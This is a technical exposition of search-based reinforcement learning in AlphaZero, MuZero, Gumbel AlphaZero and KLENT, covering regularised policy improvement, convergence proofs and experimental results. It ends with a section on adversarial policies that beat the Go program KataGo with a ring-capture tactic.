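These matches measure the network and the search together. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind also measured the network alone. After 40 days of training, the full program was rated 5,185 Elo, while the network on its own, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. That was slightly below the first version of AlphaGo, which used search and was rated 3,144. The version that defeated the world champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 100 games to 0, but without search, its network would have been expected to lose to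 it.

The gap of 2,130 Elo shows that the network had not learned everything its search could find, so the loop had not reached a fixed point. The figure overstates how far away that point was, because the program had five seconds per move in these tests, enough for several times the 1,600 simulations it used in training. But the gap is still much wider than the 171 Elo gap that remained at the end of training in Hex.

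### The problem that visit counts approximately solve

PUCT began as a hand-designed rule. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed what it computes. Take one position with m legal moves and N simulations so far. Define the visit distribution as

p(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (m + N),

where the extra visit for each move avoids division by zero, and define

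λ = k√N / (m + N).

The PUCT score can then be written exactly as Q(a) + λπ(a)/p(a).

Now consider a different task: choose a distribution y over the moves that maximises

Σₐ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π, y), where KL(π, y) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/y(a)).

The first part of the objective is the expected search value of y, and the second penalizes moving away from the network's policy π. As y(a) increases, the objective grows at the rate Q(a) + λπ(a)/y(a), which is the PUCT score with y in place of p. PUCT therefore gives each simulation to the move whose extra probability would raise the objective fastest. Each visit to a move lowers its bonus, until another move has the highest score.

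At the maximum, shifting probability from one move to another brings no gain, so all the scores equal the same number c. Solving for y gives

y(a) = λπ(a) / (c − Q(a)),

where c is larger than every Q(a) and makes the probabilities sum to one. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, derive the formula in this way and find c by Newton's method.

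The earlier three-action example had the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the action values (0, 0, 1). With λ = 0.5, c is 1.153 and the target is (0.22, 0.13, 0.65). One exact round therefore raises the probability of the best action from 0.20 to 0.65, a second raises it to 0.87, and a third to 0.96. After that, each round cuts the total probability of the other two actions to about a third of what it was.

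With k = 2, λ is 0.5 after nine simulations. If the search knew the action values from the start, PUCT would divide these nine simulations 2, 1 and 6. The best action would get a share of 0.67, close to the exact 0.65. With the same k and more simulations, the exact target moves further from the network's policy:

| Simulations | λ | Best action's probability after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
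| 100 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| 800 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

For large N, λ falls roughly as 1/√N. A long search therefore relies more on its own values and less on the network's policy.

The target is an improvement in the sense that the policy maximising this objective has an expected search value at least as high as that of the network's own policy. The network's policy has a penalty of zero, so its objective equals its expected search value, and the maximising policy must score at least as high even after its penalty is subtracted. Because this gain is guaranteed only on the search's own estimates, the exact solution is what Oren and colleagues call a greedification operator.

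The direction of the KL penalty also affects how much probability bad actions keep. The penalty becomes infinite if y gives zero probability to an action that the network might play, so the exact target never eliminates an action. If the two arguments of KL were exchanged, the solution would multiply each probability by e^(Q(a)/λ), as in one of the earlier improvement steps. At 800 simulations, that target would leave the two bad actions about three chances in a million. The target that AlphaZero approximates leaves them nearly 6 per cent, so the next search is more likely to examine them again.

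### Where counts and the exact solution differ

Visit counts are whole numbers, so they can only approximate the exact solution. If the solution stays constant during the search, Grill and colleagues prove that each action's probability computed from the counts is within (m − 1)/(m + N) of its exact value, where m is the number of actions and N is the number of simulations. With 18 possible actions, the most in an Atari game, this bound is 0.74 after 5 simulations and 0.25 after 50. For a chess position with 35 legal moves and 800 simulations, it is 0.04. In a real search the values keep changing, so the solution changes too. A strong line discovered late changes Q at once, but it may take many more simulations before the counts reflect it.

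The difference is clearest for rare moves. If the third action in the example began with a probability of only 0.001, the exact target at λ = 0.5 would still give it 0.50, provided its value of 1 was known. The penalty for leaving the current policy therefore does little to suppress a good move. The greater obstacle is that the search may never try the move, which would leave its value unknown.

Grill and colleagues tested the exact solution in MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero learns a model that predicts the rewards, values and policies that follow a sequence of actions, and it searches inside this model, so it doesn't need the rules of its environment. The experiments used a scaled-down version with smaller networks. The modified program used the exact solution instead of visit counts as the training target and instead of PUCT inside the search. It also drew its actions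 from the exact solution.

In the Atari game Ms Pacman, the modified program learned faster and reached clearly higher scores than the unmodified one with 5 simulations per move, averaged over eight training runs. Their results were comparable from about 24 simulations. Both programs did better with 50 simulations than with 5, but the modified one was then only marginally ahead. Grill and colleagues had tuned the settings for the unmodified program on this game, which makes the modified program's advantage at 5 simulations more convincing.

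They also tested the changes separately. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from the new training target. With 50, the new target made no noticeable difference, and the gain came from changing how the search chose its moves. This fits the theory, because five visits can express probabilities only in steps of one fifth, while 50 visits give a much finer target. But positions deep in the tree receive few visits even in a long search. Gumbel AlphaZero, a later version of the algorithm, fixes the failure at small budgets differently.

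Frankston and Howard do not use PUCT. Their search divides its simulations according to the network's policy, then applies the exact formula at every position, from the ends of the lines of play back to the root. The search does not shift effort towards promising moves as results come in, but it can send many positions to the graphics processor together. In Connect Four, Dots and Boxes and Othello, networks trained this way matched those trained with the usual search in roughly a third of the time.

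Visit counts change slowly, which may offer some protection against evaluation errors. A single simulation that ends in a badly overrated position can give a rarely tried move a high average value. The exact formula immediately shifts much of the probability to that move, whereas the visit counts change substantially only if further simulations also favour it.

### What the convergence proofs cover

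The policy improvement theorem covers a single step, but a tree search looks further ahead, which introduces new difficulties. A small decision tree from Frankston and Howard illustrates them. In state s, going left ends the game with a reward of 1, and going right leads to state t. In t, going left ends the game with a reward of −3, and going right ends it with a reward of 2.

Suppose that the current policy always goes left. Its value is 1 in s and −3 in t. A two-step search finds that going right twice earns 2, so it recommends going right in both states. A complete switch raises the value of s from 1 to 2. But suppose that training moves the policy only a fraction f of the way, so that it goes right with probability f in each state. The value of s is then

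1 − 4f + 5f².

For f = 0.1 this is 0.65, less than the original value of 1. The update raises the value of s only if f exceeds 0.8, because going right in s is a mistake unless the policy usually goes right in t as well. A one-step improvement avoids this problem by changing only the choice in t. Going right there is better whatever the policy does elsewhere, so any fraction of that change helps.

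Efroni, Dalal and colleagues proved the general result in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A partial update towards a one-step greedy policy never makes the policy worse if the values are exact, but a partial update towards a multi-step greedy policy can. This matters for AlphaZero because its training moves the network gradually. The danger is smaller when search chooses the moves, since a new search could find the right move again, but the network playing alone has no such correction.

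A second problem arises if the learner uses the search to improve its policy but ignores the search when updating its values. In the same tree, the search selects the move right in s because it has found a reward of 2 beyond t. If the learner then updates the value of s from its stored value for t, which is still −3, the value of s falls from 1 to −3. In *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Efroni and colleagues showed that repeated updates of this kind may fail to converge. They proposed updating from the value the search found for the position after the chosen move, which is 2 here. With an exact search of depth h and discount factor γ, the error bound is then multiplied by γ^h in each round. For γ = 0.9 and h = 5, the bound falls by about 41 per cent per round.

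AlphaZero avoids this mistake by training its value on the final results of games rather than on stored estimates. MuZero uses the same kind of target in board games. In Atari games, it adds up ten steps of rewards and the search's value for the position reached.

Shah, Xie and Xu analysed a complete loop of search and supervised learning in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020). They first fixed a gap in the usual proof that MCTS finds accurate values. The original proof relied on a logarithmic bonus for rarely tried moves, while theirs uses a polynomial bonus, the same general form as PUCT's. They then combined the search with nearest-neighbour learning, which estimates a state's value from similar states where a search has already run. Each round reduces the error over the whole state space. The number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+4),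 where d is the dimension of the state space. If d is 10, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many samples.

AlphaZero meets few of the conditions behind these results. The proofs by Efroni and colleagues concern a single decision-maker with discounted rewards, whereas AlphaZero plays both sides of an undiscounted game. They also assume that the search solves its limited problem exactly, or with an error below some bound in every state, but AlphaZero samples a small part of the tree and fills in the rest with network values. The proof by Shah and colleagues requires training states that cover the whole space and values that change smoothly between neighbouring states. AlphaZero trains only on the positions its own games reach, and in chess or Go, moving a single piece or stone can turn a win into a loss. None of these proofs describes what a deep network will output for a position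 unlike those in its training data. They show which versions of the loop are sound under ideal conditions, but the evidence that AlphaZero works is still experimental.

### How much of the learning comes from search

Search gives AlphaZero better policy targets, changes which positions enter its training data, and strengthens its play after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these effects in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* by removing or altering parts of MuZero in control tasks, Atari games and 9×9 Go. Search was most useful during learning, both for improving the policy and for producing more useful training data. Shallow trees did as well as more elaborate searches except in the tasks that demanded the hardest reasoning. The experiments only tested what MuZero loses without search, so a method designed to work without it might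 still do just as well.

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Two-Player Games*, built such a method, called KLENT. It keeps the improvement step and the fitting step but uses no tree. One network outputs both the policy and an estimated value Q(s, a) for every move. The training target is

y(a) ∝ exp[(Q(s, a) + β log π(a|s)) / (α + β)].

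The constant β controls a KL penalty that keeps each update gradual. The constant α controls a reward for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. This reward keeps the policy from becoming deterministic. Ota and colleagues set α to 0.03 and β to 0.1 in their board-game experiments.

The entropy term changes the policy that repeated rounds converge to. With fixed action values, AlphaZero's exact target would eventually concentrate on the best action, while KLENT converges to probabilities proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). In the three-action example with α = 0.5, the best action's probability would settle at 0.79. As α approaches zero, this limiting policy approaches optimal play.

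Ota and colleagues prove that KLENT converges to this kind of fixed point in two-player games of limited length. The proof works backwards from the end of the game, because the values just before the end settle first and then stabilise the positions that lead to them. They also study games in which both players choose simultaneously, where self-play can cycle. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the update converges near the solution if α(α + 2β) > 1. With β = 1, the policies settled for α = 0.5 and oscillated for α = 0.3, as the condition predicts. The constants used for the board games fall far below that threshold, but players take turns in those games, so the proof for games of limited length is the relevant one.

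The experiments covered Animal Shogi, Gardner Chess (on a 5×5 board), 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello. Ota and colleagues measured how much training each method needed by counting its calls to the game simulator. KLENT needed 75 million calls to reach an average win rate of 50 per cent against fixed opponents. Gumbel AlphaZero, the best of the methods they compared it with, needed 300 million. In this test every program played directly from its policy, without search.

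After 800 million calls, they added an 800-simulation search to each program and played it against a baseline that also searched. These were the win rates, in per cent:

| Game | AlphaZero | Gumbel AlphaZero | KLENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 31 | 67 | 63 |
| Gardner Chess | 64 | 70 | 81 |
| 9×9 Go | 7 | 37 | 89 |
| Hex | 8 | 47 | 98 |
| Othello | 51 | 47 | 55 |

The large differences are in Go and Hex. The small lead in Othello and the small deficit in Animal Shogi could both be due to chance. Ota and colleagues suggest that KLENT gains most in games with many legal moves, where a search needs many simulations. The average number of legal moves was 42 in 9×9 Go and 91 in Hex, but below 10 in Animal Shogi and Gardner Chess. Othello fits this explanation less well, because it averaged only 8 legal moves and KLENT still learned markedly faster there when the programs played without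 search.

Part of KLENT's advantage comes from how it trains its value estimates rather than from removing the tree. AlphaZero trains them on final results, whereas KLENT uses λ-returns, which blend final results with the network's estimates of later positions and so reduce the effect of chance. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty weight in AlphaZero's target.) When Ota and colleagues trained KLENT on final results instead, its performance fell, especially in Go and Hex. No search-based program in the comparison used λ-returns, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the fourfold gain comes from dropping search.

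Measuring cost in simulator calls also favours a method without search. If a search makes 32 calls per move, a program without one can play 32 moves with the same number of calls and learn from many more games. This is an advantage when computing time is scarce, but it is weaker evidence of the level each method would eventually reach. On the full 19×19 Go board, Ota and colleagues describe KLENT's learning as competitive with AlphaZero's, a weaker result than on the small board. They also say that search may still be better for those with thousands of processors.

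Ablations show that KLENT needs its regularised update. Without the entropy term, the policy in Animal Shogi became almost deterministic, and its win rate rose to 75 per cent before declining. Without the KL penalty, the policy changed more abruptly and performance fell. AlphaZero's visit counts restrain the policy in some of the same ways, by keeping the target near the current policy and leaving some probability on weaker moves. But KLENT has no search tree, so it can't use lookahead to correct a faulty action value before the policy learns from it. The correction has to come from the results of later games.

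## Gumbel AlphaZero and searches that make the policy worse

A search with few simulations can make AlphaZero's policy worse even if it values every move it tries correctly. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a three-action example. The policy's probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the action values are (0, 0, 1), so the policy's expected value is 0.2. A search that uses two simulations to try the two most probable actions then chooses between two actions worth 0. Danihelka and colleagues replaced the parts of AlphaZero that allow this, producing Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, which searches inside a learned model.

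### What repeated rounds do to the best action

AlphaZero's PUCT rule makes the same mistake here. If untried actions start with a value of zero and the program adds no noise, PUCT tries action 1, action 2 and action 1 again, and reaches action 3 only in the fourth simulation. After two simulations, the visit-count target is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0). If training moves the policy halfway to its target in each round, the best action gradually disappears:

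| Rounds completed | Policy | Expected value | Simulations needed to reach action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.20 | 4 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.10 | at least 8 |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.05 | at least 18 |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.475, 0.025) | 0.025 | at least 38 |

The search doesn't try action 3 because its probability is low, and training then lowers that probability further. A slightly longer search would have found the action at the start, but after three rounds, finding it would take almost ten times as many simulations. The policy approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0), a fixed point with value 0, while the optimal value is 1. The learner can't detect this because its values for the tried actions are correct and its network reproduces the target almost perfectly. Exact policy iteration can't get stuck at this policy because it compares all the actions in every round.

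AlphaZero's random noise at the root would sometimes bring action 3 into the search, but Danihelka and colleagues point out that noise doesn't guarantee an improvement, because it can also spoil an already optimal policy. Noise is also unlikely to find one particular good move when there are far more moves than simulations. Go on a 19×19 board has 362 possible actions, and some of their experiments use only two simulations.

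### Choosing candidates with Gumbel noise

The fix starts with a known way of sampling from a policy, which uses Gumbel noise. This noise is −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If we add independent Gumbel noise g(a) to log π(a) for every action, action a has the highest total with probability exactly π(a). The n actions with the highest totals are distributed like n draws from the policy without replacement.

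The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw g(a) once for every action.
2. Take as candidates the n actions with the highest g(a) + log π(a).
3. Use the search to find the value q(a) of each candidate.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any increasing function.

Suppose the noise in the example is (0.2, −0.3, 0.9). The totals in step 2 are about −0.49, −1.50 and −0.71, so actions 1 and 3 become the candidates. With σ(q) = q, the last step adds 1 to action 3's total, raising it to 0.29. Action 1's total stays at −0.49, so action 3 is chosen.

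If the candidates' values are correct, this can't lower the expected value, even when the search doesn't try every action. The candidate with the highest total in step 2, b, is an ordinary sample from the policy, so its expected value is the policy's own value. Any candidate that overtakes b in step 4 started with a lower total, so it must have gained more from σ. Since σ is increasing, that candidate has a higher value than b. The final choice is therefore at least as good as b for every draw of the noise, and so at least as good on average.

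Step 4 must reuse the noise from step 2. Otherwise the policy's probabilities count twice, once when an action becomes a candidate and again when it is compared with the other candidates. If σ is so weak that the values have almost no influence, reusing the noise gives action 3 a probability of 0.2, the same as under the policy. Fresh noise in step 4 lowers this to 0.157, so the search would make the policy worse.

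In the board game experiments, σ(q) is (50 + the largest visit count) × q, so a difference of 1 in value almost always decides the choice. The search then picks the best action, action 3, whenever it is among the candidates. Two draws without repeats include action 3 with probability 0.486, compared with 0.36 when draws can repeat. Two simulations therefore raise the expected value from 0.2 to 0.486, whereas in the earlier search they reduced it to 0.

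### Dividing a larger budget by sequential halving

In a real game, one simulation gives only a rough estimate of a move's value. When Gumbel AlphaZero has more simulations than candidate moves, it allocates them by sequential halving. The search divides its budget equally among phases, gives each remaining candidate the same number of simulations within a phase, and then discards the half with the lowest g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a)).

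With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, the search has four phases of about 50 simulations. Each candidate gets 3 visits in the first phase. The eight that remain get 6 more each, the four that remain after that get 12 more, and the last two get 25 more. The last two therefore end with 46 visits each, and the eight eliminated first have 3.

PUCT comes from a problem where the aim is to limit the total loss over all trials. At the root of a search, bad trials only use up computing time, and only the final choice matters. Sequential halving is better suited to making that choice because it keeps testing the moves that score close to the leading one. Below the root, the standard Gumbel programs still use PUCT. A fuller version replaces it there too, but this helped only slightly in 9×9 Go.

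### Training on completed values

The network could simply learn to predict the chosen action, and Danihelka and colleagues say that this would be enough for many applications. But the search has also learned something about the other candidates. To use this information, the program assigns a value to every action. It keeps q(a) for the actions it tried and gives all the others the policy's own expected value, V. The target is then

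π′ = softmax(log π + σ(completed Q)),

which means multiplying each π(a) by e to the power σ(completed Q(a)) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

In the example, V is 0.2. With σ(q) = q, the targets depend on which actions the search tried:

| Actions tried | Completed values | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | (0, 0.2, 1) | (0.355, 0.260, 0.386) |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 0.2) | (0.479, 0.287, 0.234) |
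| All three | (0, 0, 1) | (0.372, 0.223, 0.405) |

In the second row, the best action gains probability even though the search never tried it. The two tried actions were worse than the policy's average, so the remaining action must be better than average. If training reproduces this target exactly and the search again tries only actions 1 and 2, the best action's probability rises to 0.278 in the next round. It is then the second most probable action, so even a search confined to the top two would try it. Changing only the target is therefore enough to stop this search from driving the policy to the fixed point worth 0.

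This target can't lower the expected value if V and the values of the tried actions are correct. An action is better than the policy's average exactly when it is better than the average of the other actions. Relative to the untried actions, the target makes tried actions more likely if they are better than the policy's average and less likely if they are worse. Untried actions keep their proportions to one another.

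In practice the program has to estimate V. If the estimate is too low, untried actions lose probability for no good reason. Danihelka and colleagues found that a blend of the value network's prediction and the policy-weighted average value of the tried actions worked better than the prediction alone. In the second row of the table, the blend would be about 0.067 even if the network's prediction were perfect, and the best action's probability would rise only to 0.211.

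### 9×9 Go with 2 to 200 simulations

Danihelka and colleagues trained MuZero and Gumbel MuZero on 9×9 Go with 2, 4, 16, 32 or 200 simulations per move. They tested every program with 800 simulations, so the results reflect how much each had learned. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations in training, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably even with two. Each setting had only two training runs, but the difference between learning and not learning is large.

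The smaller searches also speed up training. When self-play was the bottleneck, a training step with 32 simulations took about a sixth as long as one with 200, and a step with 4 took less than a twentieth as long. Even with 400 simulations on the full Go board, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero. On the Atari game Ms Pacman, MuZero failed to learn with 4 simulations or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero again learned with 2. Sequential halving can't explain that result, because a search with no more than 18 simulations, the number of actions in the game, tries each candidate only once.

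The number of simulations ordinary AlphaZero needs to start learning depends on the implementation. In experiments on 9×9 Go by Ota and colleagues, AlphaZero with two simulations won 7 per cent of games against a baseline program after 200 million simulator calls, and only 8 per cent after 800 million. Over the same period, its win rate rose from 16 to 61 per cent with four simulations and from 20 to 69 per cent with eight. Four simulations were therefore enough in this case, whereas MuZero still failed with 16.

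Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) reported results less favourable to very small searches in *MiniZero*, an independent comparison. They trained standard AlphaZero and MuZero with 200 simulations per move, and Gumbel versions of each with 2 and 16, for the same number of training steps. In 9×9 Go, the standard programs were strongest. Gumbel AlphaZero with 2 simulations learned slowly but ended near the level of the version with 16. Gumbel MuZero with 2 was the weakest of the six programs, perhaps because 2 simulations were too few for it to learn an accurate model of the game.

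Comparing programs after equal numbers of training steps favours large searches, though, because their steps take longer. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared programs after equal training time in Othello. Gumbel AlphaZero with two simulations completed 972,000 training steps in the time AlphaZero with 200 simulations completed 60,000, and the two reached similar strength. Two simulations are therefore a reasonable choice when computing time is limited, but the program learns less from each game.

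The guarantee has also made the method attractive outside games. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) uses Gumbel search to guide an exact solver for optimisation problems, where a search can run only a small number of simulations compared with the number of available actions.

### When the values are wrong

So far we have assumed that the search uses the true value of every action it tries. A real search has only estimates, most of which come from the network. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which extends Gumbel search to actions such as joint movements, states that improvement depends on reliable value estimates and on the search passing them correctly back to the root.

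More search reduces the errors but doesn't remove them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) compares AlphaZero with a simpler method that trains only a value function and plays the move that looks best one step ahead. In Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, AlphaZero's value error shrank as its search grew from 32 to 512 simulations, but at 512 it was still higher than the simpler method's.

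Errors do particular harm when an improvement step takes a maximum. Suppose that there are ten actions and the policy chooses among them evenly. One action is worth 0.5, and the learner knows its value exactly. The other nine are worth 0.4 each, but their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Every estimate is correct on average. The highest of the nine uncertain estimates nevertheless averages about 0.7, and at least one of them exceeds 0.5 about 96 per cent of the time. Greedy selection therefore nearly always takes a worse action and earns 0.404 on average, less than the 0.41 earned by choosing at random. Statisticians call this the winner's curse: the winning estimate is likely to owe part of its lead to a lucky error. (A reward model that ranks many samples from a language model creates the same problem.)

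Gumbel AlphaZero has some protection because it includes log π(a) both when choosing an action and in its training target. A new value estimate has to outweigh the policy's existing preference, and σ sets how much the estimate counts. Danihelka and colleagues tested this in the Atari game Beam Rider, where the program can't see everything that affects its score. Performance got worse when they weighted the values heavily enough to overwhelm the policy.

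Another option is to search less while the estimates are poor. Wu and colleagues trained Gumbel programs with two simulations at first and up to 200 near the end, keeping the total the same as if they had used 16 throughout. In both Go and Othello, these programs were weaker than the fixed-16 versions for most of training but finished stronger. In Othello, Gumbel AlphaZero gained 276 Elo in the last sixth of training, as its searches grew beyond 16 simulations. The schedule worked less well on Atari, where it beat a fixed number of simulations in only 25 of 57 games. In Gravitar, two simulations beat 50 throughout. Wu and colleagues suggest that the game is so hard to predict that the learned model's errors grow as the search looks further ahead.

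### An update that allows for uncertainty

Gumbel AlphaZero gives the values of all actions in a position the same weight, which grows with the largest visit count there. The value of an action with 3 visits therefore counts as much as that of an action with 46. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren and colleagues give each action its own weight.

Their update starts from the estimated advantage Â(a), the action's estimated value minus the average estimate under the current policy. The new policy is

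π′(a) ∝ π(a) exp[w(a) Â(a)/β], where w(a) = τ²/(τ² + σ²(a)).

Here σ²(a) is the variance of the error in the estimated advantage, and τ² is the assumed variance of the true advantages. (This σ² is unrelated to the function σ in Gumbel search.) The constant β limits how far the policy moves in one round. If an estimate is exact, w(a) is 1 and the update uses the full estimated advantage. As the estimate becomes less certain, w(a) falls towards zero and the update leaves the action's weight almost unchanged.

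If τ is 0.1 in the ten-action example, the weight is about 0.74 for the action with the known value and 0.22 for each of the others. If one of the uncertain actions has a lucky estimate of 0.7 and the estimates average 0.41, that action's advantage shrinks from 0.29 to 0.064, while the known action's advantage shrinks only from 0.09 to 0.066. The update therefore slightly favors the known action, which is the better one, although its estimate is 0.2 lower.

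The shrinkage is a standard result in statistics. If the true advantages are normally distributed around zero and the errors are normal and unbiased, w(a)Â(a) is the best estimate of the true advantage. Oren and colleagues then choose the policy that maximizes expected value under these corrected estimates minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. The word "optimal" in the title refers to this objective. They acknowledge that other assumptions would give other updates.

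The formula must use advantages rather than raw values. Oren and colleagues give an example with two actions worth 1 and 2, a policy of (0.3, 0.7), and weights of 10 and 1 after dividing by β. With advantages, the update moves nearly all the probability to the better action. With raw values, the worse action gets nearly all of it, because its exponent is 10 × 1 = 10 while the better action's is only 1 × 2 = 2. The policy's expected value then falls from 1.7 to about 1.

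### What its convergence proof requires

Oren and colleagues prove that each update raises the expected value computed from the estimates, unless the actions the policy plays already have the same estimated value. As before, this doesn't guarantee a rise in the true value. They also prove that over repeated rounds, with probability one, the policy's value converges to the optimum and the probability of every suboptimal action goes to zero.

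The proof tracks the ratio between the probabilities of the best action and a worse one. Once the values have settled, each round adds an average of Δ/β to the logarithm of this ratio, where Δ is the difference between the two actions' true values. For Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, that is 0.2 per round, or 10 after 50 rounds, which multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. Errors largely cancel over time because each round draws new ones with mean zero.

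The proof requires finitely many states and actions, episodes of limited length, and an initial policy that gives every action some probability. It also requires the errors in the estimates to be normal, independent and unbiased, with variances that the learner knows and that shrink to zero. A network's errors don't behave like this, because the same network, or one trained from it, supplies the estimates every round. If it overrated the worse action by 0.3 every time, the average change in the logarithm would be −0.4 per round instead of 0.2. The loop would then converge on the worse action, which the proof doesn't rule out when the errors are biased.

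Oren and colleagues tested the effect of bias in 20 small mazes. With exact values plus unbiased noise, their update beat every alternative they tried, including greedy selection and rules that penalise uncertain actions. Its lead grew with the noise. When they replaced the exact values with rough estimates from a single update step, their update still did best, but by less, and its lead no longer grew in the same way.

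### Tests in Go and chess

For board games, Oren and colleagues put the new update into Gumbel AlphaZero and assumed that the variance of an action's value is inversely proportional to its visit count. They trained programs on 9×9 Go with 64 simulations per move and five runs per version. After 34 million training frames, programs trained with the new update were 107.8 Elo ahead of those trained with the usual one, an expected score of about 65 per cent.

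The lead grew to 277 Elo, an expected score of about 83 per cent, when the network also learned to predict a separate value for each action. The search used these predictions for untried actions instead of giving them all the same completed value. Separate predictions contain more information but also more error. The same addition made ordinary Gumbel AlphaZero weaker, which supports the idea that the new update gains by discounting unreliable estimates. Some of the lead may come from tuning, however, because Oren and colleagues tuned the constants of their own update on this game with 64 simulations but kept the published settings for the usual update.

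They also compared the updates without retraining, giving every version of the search the same network and budgets of 8, 24, 64, 128 and 256 simulations in 9×9 Go and chess. The new update with separate action values was the strongest version at every budget in both games. The chess result is useful evidence because they hadn't tuned the update for chess. But this comparison measures how well the search plays with a given network, not whether a network learns more from the new update over repeated rounds.

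Without the separate action values, the new update matched or beat the usual one at most budgets but did worse at 8 and 24 simulations, the small budgets for which Danihelka and colleagues designed their method. Oren and colleagues suggest tuning the constants for the intended budget.

Visit counts are also an imperfect measure of certainty. The search visits an action often partly because its early estimates were high, so a frequently visited action can still be overrated. This bias, the winner's curse, doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of visits. When Oren and colleagues train the separate action values, they therefore give frequently visited actions less extra weight than unbiased estimates would justify.

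To check the assumption of normal errors, they compared the network's action values with its own evaluations one move later in 8,192 Go positions. The differences were roughly normal, but with more extreme values than a normal distribution. This check can't detect an error that the network makes both before and after the move. If the network misjudges a whole type of position, both evaluations may be wrong by the same amount, so their difference will be close to zero.

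## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple attack

Matches between versions of the same program may never reveal a weakness they share. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, had such a weakness. It learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any human, but in 2022 it lost most of its games against an attacking program that amateurs can beat.

### Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo

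Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained the attacker with a variant of KataGo's method. The attacker was a small network that started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. Only the attacker's moves became training data, so it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. Its tree search worked as usual on its own turns, but sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. This method requires running KataGo's network on any position, but doesn't require seeing its weights.

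An attacker that starts with random play would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so it trained first against early, weak versions and moved to a later one whenever it won often enough. Once it reached the latest version, the training procedure lengthened KataGo's searches in stages, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first attacker found a trick with passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, territory that still contains enemy stones doesn't count. Playing without search, KataGo passed before it had removed the attacker's scattered stones. The attacker then passed too and won on points, in 99.9 per cent of games. KataGo's network had put its own chance of winning above 99.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding such passes and trained a second attacker against the protected program. It found a different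 weakness, which also worked against the original KataGo:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the second attacker |
|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo needs only about 128 simulations per move to surpass the best human players, while running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker used 600 simulations per move, and its training took 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

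The attacker beats KataGo but is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. KataGo would easily beat the same beginners, so these players can't be ranked on a single scale of strength.

### A ring of stones

In Go, touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker starts by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. Over about the next hundred moves, the attacker encloses the ring from outside, captures it and wins the game. Until late in this process, KataGo could save the ring with moves that a person who has played for a few months might find. But it estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the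 estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

To test whether the ring itself caused the network's errors, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The difference broke the ring but did not change the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

The attack also works on programs that the attacker was not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. Humans can carry out the attack more reliably. An expert player on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server. The same player won even after giving the bot nine extra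 stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other people have since used rings to beat several other top programs.

### Why self-play may leave the error in place

The likely explanation is that KataGo supplied both the positions it trained on and most of the scores in its search. According to David Wu, KataGo's creator, ring-shaped groups are normally very rare, so the value network has few examples to learn from. If the network overrates their safety, it does so for both sides when KataGo plays itself. The side with the ring doesn't protect it, and the other side has no reason to attack it. The ring survives, and the result enters the training data as evidence that it was safe, even though the result only shows what happens when KataGo plays both sides from that position.

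Search can fail to correct the network's mistakes because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If a capture is eight moves away, a line of five moves ends in a position where the network still rates the ring as safe. And if the policy network gives the capturing moves little probability, the search seldom follows them to the end, where the rules determine the outcome.

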